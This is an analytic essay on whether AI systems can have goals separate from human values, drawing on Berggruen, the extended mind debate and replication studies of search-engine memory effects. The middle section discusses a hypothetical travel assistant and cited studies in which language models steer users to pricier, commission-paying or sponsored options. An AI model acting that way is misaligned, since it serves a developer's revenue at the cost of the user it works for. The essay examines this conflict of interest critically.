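# Whether AI systems can have goals separate from human values: the extended-mind and co-evolution arguments

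## The question and the terms it needs

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can have goals separate from human values is a question for both philosophy and AI safety research. Some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers reject the usual framing, in which humanity and machines are two parties and one will end up serving the other. In *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-Intelligent Child?*, Nicolas Berggruen (2021) calls the choice between servants and masters misleading because it treats AI and humans "as if they were fundamentally separate categories." Berggruen is an investor who chairs the Berggruen Institute and publishes the magazine Noema, where the essay also appears. He writes that digital maps have already changed people's sense of space, and that the software behind news feeds has changed what they know about politics. He sees a hybrid of human and machine emerging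 from this and urges readers to think of the two as "a single, conjoined, inseparable system."

If he is right, there is a problem with the premises of alignment, the large research field that works to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Alignment researchers compare what a system aims at with what people want, which assumes that these are two different things. Yet Berggruen still worries about AI systems. In the same essay, he asks how to bring them up so that they will "venerate us rather than slay us." Nobody could fear being slain by something inseparable from us in every respect, so "separate" must have more than one meaning here.

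### Goals, values and AI agents

A system has a goal when it acts in ways that bring about a certain state of affairs and continues to do so when circumstances change. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees has a goal in this minimal sense, whether somebody opens a window or lights the stove. The definition does not require consciousness or desire. A system has a goal of its own when the goal belongs to the system itself and not just to the people who made it or use it. The thermostat's goal is not its own, since whoever turns the dial sets the temperature. Theories differ on what a machine would need to have a goal of its own.

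Values are standing preferences by which a person or a system ranks options. A woman who values quiet will prefer a hotel room facing the courtyard to one facing the street, in any city and at most prices. Getting the courtyard room for Friday night is a goal, and it ends once she has the room. The drawback of this definition is that it comes close to the economist's picture of a person as a set of ranked preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research has adopted that picture without settling on a concrete theory of human values, and has thereby narrowed the range of values with which anyone could align an AI system. Many people, for instance, would refuse to rank loyalty to a friend against a sum of money.

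A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, to predict what text comes next. Its developer then trains it further, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer. ChatGPT runs on language models with this further training. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account and choosing intermediate goals along the way. An agent told to arrange a weekend in the mountains may start by looking up train times, although nobody explicitly gave it that goal.

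An older reason for denying that language models have goals has nothing to do with merging. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was new, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and his colleague Jacob Browning wrote that chatbots "don't have any intrinsic goals they want to accomplish through conversation," a remark that Noema's *The AI We Empower Will Demand More From Us* quotes. They argue that the machine lacks something a person has, while Berggruen argues that the machine was never a separate thing. Agents that work through a long task by themselves make LeCun and Browning's claim harder to defend than it was for chatbots, but they don't affect Berggruen's.

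### Origin, content, control and bearer

Goals can be separate in four ways, none of them specific to computers: where they came from (origin), what they aim at (content), who can change them (control) and whose they are (bearer).

A girl whose parents are both doctors grows up wanting to practise medicine. Her goal is not separate from theirs in origin, because she picked it up from them. If she had instead taken up free diving after reading a library book, against her family's values, her goal would be separate in origin.

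Two goals can differ in content even if the difference shows only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a car dealer pays his salesman a bonus for every car he sells. The dealer's goal is profit and the salesman's is the bonus, and in most weeks the same sales serve both. But on the last afternoon of a bad month, the salesman sells a car at a loss to reach his sales target, which serves his goal and not the dealer's.

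Control over an agent's goals can be partial, and who has it can depend on which goal is meant and how much time there is. A training school teaches a guide dog its job, and the blind handler then directs it from street to street by command. Trainers also teach the dog to disobey any command that would take the handler into traffic. The handler can change where the dog is going but cannot override this refusal at the kerb, though the school could train it away over time.

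"Bearer" is the least familiar of the four terms. An agency sends a receptionist to an engineering firm for a week while the firm bids for a contract. She works as hard for the bid as anybody in the building, then leaves on Friday and never thinks of it again. Winning was the firm's goal, which she carried for five days. Her own goal was to earn her wages. OpenAI draws this distinction for its models in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its published rules for model behaviour. It writes that benefiting humanity is "OpenAI's goal, not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." It wants models to follow a ranked set of instructions instead, much as the receptionist does.

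The doctors' daughter shows that some of the four can hold without the others. At forty she has a goal that came from her parents and may match theirs in content, but it is hers, and only she can give it up. In *Bonding with Your Algorithm*, a talk on the Edge website, Berggruen says that separating technology from humans is "almost wrong" and adds, "If it comes from us, it's the same thing." He infers general sameness from shared origin, but this inference clearly fails for children, his favourite comparison for AI. A thermostat also comes from us, and no one thinks it has a mind of its own, so shared origin doesn't settle whether an AI system is more like the daughter or the thermostat.

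### Two arguments against separate goals

The case for inseparability contains two different arguments. The first is about minds:

1. AI is part of human thinking.
2. A part of a mind has no goals apart from the goals of that mind.
3. So AI has no goals apart from human goals.

Step 1 draws on the extended mind thesis, the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. *Position* (2026), whose subtitle begins *AI as Part of Self*, comes close to this thesis. It describes the boundary between human cognition and artificial systems as something people negotiate and can design, and it asks alignment researchers to study the person and the AI together as one cognitive system. But it does not take step 3. It warns that people may lose skills to the AI or hand over to it their authority to judge what is true, and that researchers will miss both failures as long as they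 treat the AI as an external agent. Evidently, one can accept something like step 1 and still think that much can go wrong within the joint system.

Step 2 seems to have exceptions, although it sounds like common sense. A man who is giving up smoking finds himself outside the tobacconist's. Something in him directed that walk, and would have directed a longer one if the shop had been shut. By the definition above, it had a goal, which the man sincerely disowns. A defender of step 2 will answer that the craving is one of his own goals, in conflict with another. Even if that is right, a part of a mind can still work against nearly everything else the mind is trying to do. The phrase "human thinking" in step 1 also doesn't distinguish between being part of one person's mind and being part of everybody's. This matters because one language model can serve hundreds of millions of people, many of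 whom want incompatible things.

The second argument is about influence:

1. Human values and AI values shape each other.
2. Things that shape each other cannot be cleanly separated.
3. So AI has no values separate from human values.

Biologists call the process in step 1 co-evolution when each of two parties alters the conditions under which the other changes. People clearly influence language models, since they write the text and rate the answers from which the models learn. Technology also changes the people who use it, as in Berggruen's examples of maps and news feeds.

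Much depends on what "cleanly" means in step 2. In a couple married for forty years, he may have taught her to like opera and she may have taught him to loathe cruises, until neither can say whose taste is whose. Their values are tangled in origin, but they can still conflict. If he wants to spend this summer in the mountains and she wants the sea, they will have to settle it. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the husband and wife were adults with their own tastes before they met, whereas no language model had any values before it learned from people, and children now growing up with AI will have no adult values that formed without it. The defender has yet to show whether this difference justifies the inference to step 3 or only means that the values are more deeply tangled in origin than a couple's.

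The extended-mind and co-evolution arguments also fit together less well than their conclusions suggest. Co-evolution requires two parties, each with values that the other can change, but under the extended-mind argument, there is only one. Anyone who relies on both arguments needs to explain how AI can be part of human thinking and also a partner to it.

### The travel assistant

Suppose a woman has planned her trips with an AI assistant for two years. It keeps a record that she likes old towns and quiet rooms and won't fly before nine. It makes bookings on its own initiative with her saved card, and its developer takes a 15 per cent commission from the hotel. When she mentions that she would like three nights in Lisbon, the assistant books a room at €210 a night, although an equally quiet room two streets away costs €150. She pays €180 more than she had to, and the developer earns an extra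 €27. Whose goal did the booking serve?

Similar products exist. Booking.com's assistant Lola learns about its users and can reserve a hotel or an entire trip, according to Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026), and Meta's agent Muse offered similar services earlier. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief on conflicts of interest in AI agents, describes agents that check prices against a user's learned preferences and willingness to pay, then buy with stored payment details. The commission is also ordinary, as travel sites take a cut of every room they book, according to Entrepreneur's *Hilton's AI Trip Planner Wants To Book Your Travel*. The woman is unusual mainly in her trust, since the same article reports that only 2 per cent of leisure travellers would let AI book a trip for them.

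Perhaps the booking served her, or was meant to. She has paid for good hotels before, and the assistant may have inferred that she likes to. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of language models as travel assistants, found that hints of a taste for expensive options could push a model's apparent willingness to pay to extremes. Some models also favoured whichever option was listed first. If she got the more expensive room because of its place in the list, the booking served no one's goal and the €27 was due to chance.

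The developer may instead have arranged it. Companies that deploy a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when the company's interest conflicts with the user's. They found that most leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the system prompt gently favoured sponsors. The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objected that the experiment shows only that language models follow instructions. This is a good objection about the goal's bearer. On that reading, the goal belongs to the company and the model carries it, as the receptionist carried the bid.

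In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but had the user first ask for a neutral comparison table, in a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words). Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent across ten open-source models, and from 53.0 per cent to zero across two of OpenAI's. A preference for sponsored options that disappears so easily is unlikely to be a goal of the model's own, since goals are supposed to survive a change of circumstances. The result also means that the traveller had more control than she knew, but she would have had to know to ask for the table, and an assistant that books on its own initiative gives her no chance to ask.

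Developers' rules address part of the problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and waits for approval before booking. However, the same rules rank the instructions of a company that builds on OpenAI's models above those of its customers, and they allow a shop's assistant to steer customers back to the shop's own goods. The ban on pursuing revenue for OpenAI does not by itself cover a travel firm's commission. The commercial incentive is also considerable. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, a figure that *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites in its analysis of how such companies price their plans.

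All the possible owners of the goal considered so far are human. Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, treats the choice between serving the user and serving the corporation as a separate issue from alignment. Even if an AI system's goals are inseparable from human goals, they may not be inseparable from the traveller's.

It is also possible that nobody wanted the more expensive room. The developer might have trained the assistant on past bookings that customers had rated highly. If expensive hotels happened to get high ratings, the assistant could have learned to favour expensive hotels as such, and could keep favouring them after the developer gives up commissions and instructs it to find the best value. *TourMart* (2026) offers a way to measure, in percentage points, how far an AI travel agent steers customers towards suppliers who pay the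 platform more. A similar audit could show that this assistant favours expensive hotels, and by how much, but not whether the preference is left over from human ratings, a plain malfunction, or a goal that now belongs to the assistant.

Both arguments have odd implications for the Lisbon booking. If the assistant is part of the woman's thinking, then she chose the more expensive room herself, with a part of her mind that pays a commission to someone else. The argument from mutual influence applies over a longer period. She enjoys the Lisbon hotel and asks for somewhere similar in Porto. After a few more such trips, she really does prefer expensive hotels, and the assistant that books one for her is giving her what she wants.

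## The extended mind and its critics, 1960 to 2010

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to people and computers working so closely that together they could think in ways no human brain had managed alone. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, and no other insect pollinates the tree, so neither species can do without the other.

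Licklider contrasted man-computer symbiosis with what J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man." A crane extends its operator's reach and a telescope helps an astronomer see farther, but the person supplies the initiative and decides what counts as success. Such a system contains one organism and the equipment that helps it, whereas symbiosis requires two different kinds of partner.

In 1957 Licklider kept a record of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. Once he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He wanted the machine to do this preparation and leave the conclusions to people. People would also set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years."

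Licklider did not say what would happen after the early years, but he observed that programmers told a computer exactly which steps to take, whereas people tell one another what to achieve. For example, nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with every turn written down. He expected that computers would eventually devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, as an AI agent now does when it plans a trip. He also expected the contributions of person and machine to blend in some tasks until they were hard to tell apart. He saw no conflict between this and the person setting the goal.

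### Tetris and the parity principle

Licklider considered mere extension inferior to partnership. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave extension a much stronger meaning in *The extended mind* (1998), the best-known statement of the extended mind thesis, which holds that equipment that extends a person's abilities can be part of the mind itself.

"The Extended Mind" begins with Tetris, a video game in which the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Three people must judge whether a shape will fit. The first turns it in her mind. The second can press a button that turns it on the screen. The third, living in the future, has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be as much a part of thinking as ordinary mental rotation, and the button does the same job at the same speed. Anyone who counts the implant's work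 as thinking but not the button's is assuming that thinking stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

The button example comes from research by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who had calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to help somebody think. By contrast, people pour cement into a hole in a dam because they want the hole filled.

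Clark and Chalmers draw from these cases what philosophers now call the parity principle. If a part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened inside the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking.

The principle rules out location as a reason for treating two things differently, but it allows other reasons. A calculator, for instance, is not always available to its owner in the way a brain is. Clark and Chalmers concede that this matters, and conclude that a tool must be reliably present to belong to the core of someone's thinking. They do not require perfect reliability, because the brain also loses some of its capacities during sleep and intoxication.

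### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers use the story of Inga and Otto to answer a critic who might accept all this about processes such as turning a shape but still hold that beliefs stay in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

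Many people reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address itself when he read it. But one could also say that Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. Nobody does, because the extra step doesn't help explain her walk. Clark and Chalmers think it doesn't help explain Otto's either, because he uses his notebook so constantly.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but who wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so goes to the wrong street. If the two men held different beliefs before they opened their notebooks, the difference cannot have been in their heads.

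The philosopher Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, sets the argument out in numbered steps, which come down to these:

1. The entries in the notebook do the same job for Otto as stored beliefs in his brain.
2. Stored beliefs in his brain are part of his mind.
3. Whatever does the same job as a part of his mind is also a part of his mind.
4. So the entries are part of Otto's mind.

Gertler thinks that the argument is valid and that the mistake is in step 2. She points out that the twins' heads do differ by the time they set off, because each man has just read a different address and has it in mind. She concludes that only the thoughts, sensations and desires a person is having at the moment belong to the mind in the strict sense, and that stored beliefs are no more a part of it than the notebook is. This view is consistent but has a serious drawback. A woman who values quiet still values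 it while she does her accounts, yet on Gertler's view her love of quiet would be mental only in a derivative sense for most of her life.

Clark and Chalmers do not claim that every notebook is part of its owner's mind. They list four features of Otto's case, which later writers call the trust-and-glue conditions:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he seldom acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
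2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically believes what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If a tool only partly meets the conditions, there may be no definite answer to whether it is part of the mind. In 1998 they thought the internet would fail this test for most people, and philosophers have since applied it to smartphones and language models.

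Other people can pass this test. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner may serve as the other's memory. A secretary or an accountant may hold some of their employer's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers also mention a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals, and add in brackets that one might see this as a case of extended desire. They say no more about it, although a desire is much closer to a goal than a belief about a museum's address is.

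### From beliefs to goals

In the museum story, Otto's wish to see the exhibition is in his head from the start, and the notebook only helps him fulfil it. Chalmers acknowledged this limit ten years later in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), writing that the original paper had argued only for extended beliefs and thought processes. He thought a case could also be made for extended desires, and gave the example of a memo on his iPhone listing his favourite dishes.

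Suppose Otto writes "Visit my sister on Sundays" in his notebook and then forgets that he decided to. Every Sunday he reads the entry and goes, taking the bus when the train isn't running. His behaviour is organised to get him to his sister's house and adapts when circumstances change, so there is a goal here. If Inga had made the same resolution, she would still have the goal on a Wednesday while thinking about something else. By the parity principle, Otto has the goal on Wednesday too, and the notebook entry is part of what makes this true.

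Clark gives a more ordinary example. An architect intends a building to have a certain shape and structure, down to details that are in her drawings but that she has never held in her head all at once. It would be unfair to say that she merely intends to build whatever the drawings show. This seems right, and it is enough to make extended goals plausible.

Even so, a goal is harder to extend than an address, for two reasons. First, acting on a wrong address reveals the mistake, as when Otto's twin arrives at 51st Street, finds no museum and can amend his notebook. But if somebody forges an entry in Otto's handwriting that sends him to the casino on Sundays, Otto will find the casino where he expected it, and nothing there will show him that the goal was not his. Second, only the fourth condition, that he once endorsed the entry himself, distinguishes the visits to his sister from the visits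 to the casino. This is the condition Clark and Chalmers were most willing to give up, although it is the main test of whether a goal in the notebook is Otto's own.

The other difficulty concerns who does the adapting. A notebook cannot switch from the train to the bus, so Otto has to, and that makes it easy to call the goal his. Gertler asks what happens if the store of information can act. Suppose Otto programs a robot with the contents of his notebook so that it can accompany him to the museum and remind him where he is going. If the stored states are his, and stored states can produce behaviour directly, then the robot's movements would seem to count as Otto's behaviour. Clark and Chalmers could insist that a person's behaviour must involve his own body, but then the boundary of the skin would matter after all. That reply also fails to handle Gertler's next example, in which the robot,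 acting on what Otto believed and wanted long ago, strikes his knee and makes his leg shoot out. The kick involves Otto's own body, so it would still count as something he did.

Gertler offers this as a reason to reject the extended mind thesis. A defender might accept that the robot's errands are Otto's own actions as long as he would still endorse them, but deny that the kick is. That answer is reasonable, but it makes Otto's present attitude the test of whether an action is his, and he can have an attitude to the errands whether or not the robot is part of his mind.

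### Connection and content

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that knows some arithmetic because it is coupled to a mathematician. They mean that a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other. The nerve that makes a muscle contract is connected to it about as closely as possible, but isn't part of it. They accuse Clark of assuming otherwise, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. They add that if constant use and implicit trust made a notebook part of Otto's memory, the same would be true of a rock he always carried and trusted.

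Clark replies that a single neuron in the visual system doesn't think either, although it is part of a brain that does. He argues that the notebook's connection to Otto matters because it lets the address guide what Otto says and does, as a belief would, not because it turns the notebook into a thinker. A rock holds no address, so it can't guide anything. This answers the charge of fallacy, because the four-step argument relies on the job the entries do and doesn't infer from connection alone that one thing is part of another. It doesn't prove step 1, that the entries do the same job as stored beliefs, and Adams and Aizawa make further arguments about that step.

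The marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because of how English speakers use them. Adams and Aizawa hold that thoughts have underived content, a meaning that does not depend on any convention, and that a process involving none of it is not cognitive. Clark asks us to imagine Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can call up and read later. The stored pictures would surely be part of a Martian's memory, though the writing in them is as conventional as the writing in Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa answer that they never required every part of a cognitive process to have underived content. They object to processes that have none, such as the turning of a Tetris shape on a screen when a player presses a button. This objection applies to the button taken by itself, but Clark counts the button and the player's brain as one process, and the brain supplies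 the underived content.

Underived content also matters for goals. If the symbols in a machine mean only what people have agreed they mean, then a goal stated in those symbols derives its meaning from people, and the machine has no goal of its own. Someone could reach that conclusion while denying that the machine is part of anyone's mind. Clark doubts that only brains can have underived content and suggests that artificially evolved creatures might have it too.

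Adams and Aizawa also point to features of human memory that a notebook lacks, such as people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Clark finds this parochial, since we wouldn't conclude that aliens had no memories just because they recalled the middle of a list as well as the ends. He imagines a world in which neuroscientists have spent fifty years studying only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. When they look at the rest of the brain, some philosophers insist that only the hippocampus thinks and that the rest merely sends it signals.

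Both sides of the extended-mind debate accept that thinking could extend beyond the body. Adams and Aizawa accepted this in *The bounds of cognition* (2001) and denied only that anyone had shown that thinking now does so. They were still defending their general view of cognition against Clark in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010). Their objection rests on how brains and tools work at present, so a tool that worked more like a brain could weaken it.

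### The embedded view

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert defends the embedded view, on which tools and surroundings help the mind without being parts of it. His objection to the extended mind does not depend on finding a fallacy. He accepts that people rely on their surroundings far more than psychologists once assumed. For example, a man who knows that his best friend is the only other person in the room can turn to speak to her after a quick glance for signs of life, without keeping a detailed picture of the room in his head. This saves him some mental work, but that is no reason to call the room part of his mind.

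Rupert argues that the embedded view explains the same facts as the extended mind thesis and requires fewer changes to what scientists and everyone else already believe, so we should prefer it unless the extended view can explain something more. He does not think it can. People can follow a conversation using ordinary memory, but someone who tried to do so by writing everything down and leafing back through the pages would ruin it. A science that classified both as memory would obscure the difference it needed to explain.

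Clark says the parity principle requires equal treatment of the notebook and the brain, not that the two work alike, and that a tool may count as part of the mind by doing what the brain does badly. To support a science of such mixed systems, he cites an experiment in which Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu had people program a simulated video recorder. Some could see the programme details on the screen, others had to uncover them with a mouse click, and a third group had memorised them in advance. People used whichever source was faster by milliseconds, even when that meant relying on imperfect memory instead of accurate information on the screen. Clark infers that the brain does not favour information because it is stored inside the head.

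The experiment is good evidence about how the brain selects its sources, but it doesn't settle which of the two views is right. A commuter who walks or takes the bus, whichever is faster, is equally impartial, and the bus does not become part of his body. Clark's argument from the complexity of some interactions is better. A mathematician's work with pen, paper and graphics software may follow patterns that nobody could predict by studying the brain and the tools separately. But Clark calls this an empirical bet, and Rupert (2011), reviewing his book in *Cognitive systems and the supersized mind*, was not persuaded that he had won it.

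Chalmers, who co-wrote the thesis, has his own doubt about it. The world affects the mind through perception, and the mind affects the world through action. Otto has to look at his notebook and reach for it, so perhaps the notebook is outside his mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly in "Where is my mind", his review of Clark's book in the *London Review of Books*, which defended the ordinary distinction between a creature's mind and the world it perceives and acts on.

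Chalmers concludes that the answer depends on what one wants to explain. It is natural to say that Otto walked north because he believed the museum was there, but just as natural to say that he reached for his notebook because he didn't know the address. Chalmers compares this to a drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. He still favours the thesis, because the notebook entry explains so much of what Otto does in the way that a belief would. But in the Lisbon booking, the question of why the assistant chose the room at €210 is about the dealings between the woman and her tool, and for questions of that kind even Chalmers puts the tool outside the mind.

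### Where the mind would stop

Rupert also worries that an extended mind would spread everywhere. If Otto has a telephone, he can call directory assistance, easily get a number and believe what the operator tells him. The first three conditions therefore seem to imply that he already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory. The fourth condition blocks this absurd result because he has never consciously endorsed most of those numbers. But then conscious endorsement, which happens inside the head, decides what belongs to the mind. Rupert thinks that if the head has this special role, it is more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of him.

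Clark accepts much of this but denies that it is damaging. In 2008 he judged that the four conditions admit Otto's notebook but exclude both the books on his own shelves and a phone with access to Google. He also treats the brain as the essential core, and describes human thinking as centred on the organism but not bounded by it. A mind can have a privileged core and further parts, just as a company has a head office and branches. So the directory does not refute the thesis, but it does show how much depends on the endorsement condition.

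Even that condition may be too weak. Gertler describes a woman called Elsa who finds some of her beliefs unpleasant and willingly gives control of her thoughts to a demon she mistakes for a virtuous being. The demon never sleeps, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa cannot help believing them. She has not endorsed each belief, but she gave the demon permission to choose them all. If blanket permission counts as endorsement, the demon meets all four conditions and is part of her mind. Yet when Elsa later wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, her question seems sensible, and the true answer seems to be yes.

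One can avoid this by requiring Elsa to endorse each belief separately, as Otto did when he wrote down the address. That is a fair reading of the original condition, but it would also exclude much of what people now let software decide for them. A person who gives an assistant standing permission to "book whatever suits me" has endorsed the arrangement but not the individual bookings.

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, raised a more realistic version of the deception problem in 2004. Other people can reach notebooks, diaries and maps, and some have reasons to tamper with them. Signals inside the body, by contrast, pass between parts that evolved to cooperate. Information from the senses may be deceptive, so animals have learned to check it, as a cat does when it stops to look around before crossing a lawn. Sterelny concludes that information in a shared and contested space is not part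 of the individual's mind, however useful it may be.

Clark replies that the notebook's status depends on how much Otto actually checks it. If Otto has no reason to fear forgers and reads his notebook without suspicion, it works like an internal channel. If he becomes suspicious and starts checking every entry, it stops being a proper part of his mind. The same applies to thoughts inside the head, if a person comes to distrust them because he believes aliens are inserting them. Clark also notes that the brain is hardly a secure store, since psychologists can plant false memories by quite simple means.

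This is a convincing account of when a tool feels like part of oneself. But on this account, a tool becomes part of the mind when its user stops checking it, and a user who has stopped checking is easy to exploit. A forger would want Otto to trust his notebook completely. *Taking iPhone Seriously*, a later paper on phones with satellite navigation, argues that the trust-and-glue conditions are incompatible with people's everyday responsibilities as knowers. Otto's trust may make the notebook part of him, but it is not evidence that what he finds there serves him.

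### Who sets the goals

Clark says the thesis concerns vehicles, meaning the physical things that carry a mental state, and not what the state is about. Applied to goals, it implies that a goal written in Otto's notebook may be Otto's. It does not imply that he thought of the goal himself, that it is good for him or that nobody else can alter it. The thesis also leaves open who Otto is. Clark writes that we first identify an agent as something that perceives, acts and seems to have a lasting set of goals and knowledge, and only then ask where the machinery behind its performance is. Anyone who follows this order must already have some idea of whose goals are whose before asking whether the mind extends.

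The thesis also doesn't support the step that the argument about minds most needs, which is that a part of a mind has no goals apart from that mind's goals. The waiter is a counterexample. He remembers that his regular customer loves the lamb, and may for that reason be part of the customer's desire for it, but he also wants to sell the last of the fish. A defender can answer that only the waiter's memory of the lamb belongs to the customer's mind. This is sensible, but it applies to the travel assistant too. Its record that the woman likes quiet rooms may be part of her mind, while whatever led it to the more expensive hotel is not.

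The fourth condition would draw the line roughly there, because she told the assistant about the quiet rooms but never said she wanted to pay more. Without it, a preference for expensive hotels could count as her own from the first booking, if she always accepts it and never checks it. Clark and Chalmers leave a similar case open when they ask whether Otto believes information that someone else put in his notebook.

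They are more definite about the ethics. If the mind extends into the world, they write, interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. Suppose the woman's assistant really is part of her mind, and its developer adjusts it to favour hotels that pay a higher commission. This is closer to tampering with her memory than to showing her an advertisement, and earning the commission is still the developer's goal.

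## Search engines, smartphones and automation as parts of the mind, 2003 to 2026

Otto depends on his notebook far more than most people depend on anything they carry, so showing that everybody's mind extends requires more ordinary examples. Clark (2000) used writing and arithmetic in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*. He called himself and his readers cyborgs, although he had no implants and did not even wear glasses. He developed the idea in his book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003).

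Clark begins by noting that brains are good at completing patterns, such as recalling a whole song from a few bars, but bad at long chains of steps, such as multiplying 667 by 999. People do that multiplication in small steps they know by heart, such as 9 times 7 and then 9 times 6, and write down the results as they go. Clark infers that brain, pen and paper solve the problem together, and that the pen and paper are therefore part of the mind's machinery. Rupert could accept all of this except the last inference.

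Clark also argues that people have always fitted their habits to their tools, and that once tools also adapt to each user, the line between tool and user becomes flimsy. He says he doesn't "use" his hippocampus, because there is no further Clark behind his brain to use it, and he thinks the same will be true of technology that adapts closely enough to its owner.

Clark also predicts in the book that someone who can always count on having paper may end up with a brain that cannot do the larger sums alone. *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, a short review in First Things, quotes this prediction. Clark tells readers not to fear a "post-human" future, since even our deepest mergers with technology will reflect "their thoroughly human source." This argument is close to Berggruen's inference from shared origin and has the same weakness.

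In his 2008 foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers applied the extended-mind idea to his own iPhone. He wrote that he had owned it for a month and it had already taken over some of the work of his brain. It stored numbers he would once have memorised, worked out tips and kept his plans. Friends joked that he should have it implanted. Chalmers answered that, if Clark was right, an implant would only make the phone faster and free his hands.

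Six years later, the US Supreme Court came close to saying the same thing in *Riley v. California*. Police in California had searched David Riley's smartphone without a warrant after a traffic stop, and prosecutors used photographs from it to help convict him over an earlier shooting. In the Court's opinion, Roberts (2014) remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human anatomy."

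The remark is a joke about how attached people are to their phones, and the ruling does not depend on it. American police may search the people they arrest, including their pockets, without a warrant. California's courts had extended this to any phone "immediately associated" with the arrested person. Roberts required a warrant because a phone, unlike other things in a pocket, can hold months of messages and a record of its owner's movements, and because the data on it cannot injure an officer. Treating the phone as part of Riley's person could have left him with less protection.

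### Memory and search

Heavy use of a tool can have three effects. People may rely on the tool, doing less of the work themselves when they expect to have it. They may lose skill, so that they do worse without the tool than they did before they had it. Or they may incorporate it, so that it does for them what a memory or belief in the head would do. Psychologists can measure the first two fairly directly, but neither proves the third, since the embedded view also predicts them. For example, a man who employs a cook for ten years may forget how to make an omelette, even though the cook has not become part of him.

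Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published the best-known experiments on search engines in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they took about 712 milliseconds for words such as "Google" and 591 for unrelated words. People are slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their mind, so Sparrow's team concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking of computers.

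A later study failed to replicate that result. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 published experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Eight failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The colour-naming experiment was one of the eight. FORRT's replication database entry, *Google Effects on Memory*, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the first round of data and 0.45 for both rounds together. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05.

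Sparrow's participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each word, while those in the replication held the same number throughout. Sparrow's paper also reported 46 participants when there had been 69, which misled Camerer and colleagues about how many people they needed. This gave them about an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the original size, instead of the 90 per cent they had planned. These are reasons for some caution about the replication's result, but a separate replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, didn't find convincing support for the effect either.

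The failure concerns only the first of four experiments, and the other three tested memory itself. In one, 60 Harvard students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements later remembered more of them than those who expected it to save them. In another, students recalled the folder that held a statement about 49 per cent of the time and the statement itself about 23 per cent. The British Psychological Society objected that the study did not involve the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have produced the same results. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it does little to weaken Clark and Chalmers's argument, which used a notebook as its example.

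Other researchers also had trouble repeating the memory result and described their failures at a meeting of the Association for Psychological Science, according to The Hechinger Report. Schooler and Storm (2021) found a likely reason. They reproduced the effect only when a practice round had first shown participants that the computer saved their files.

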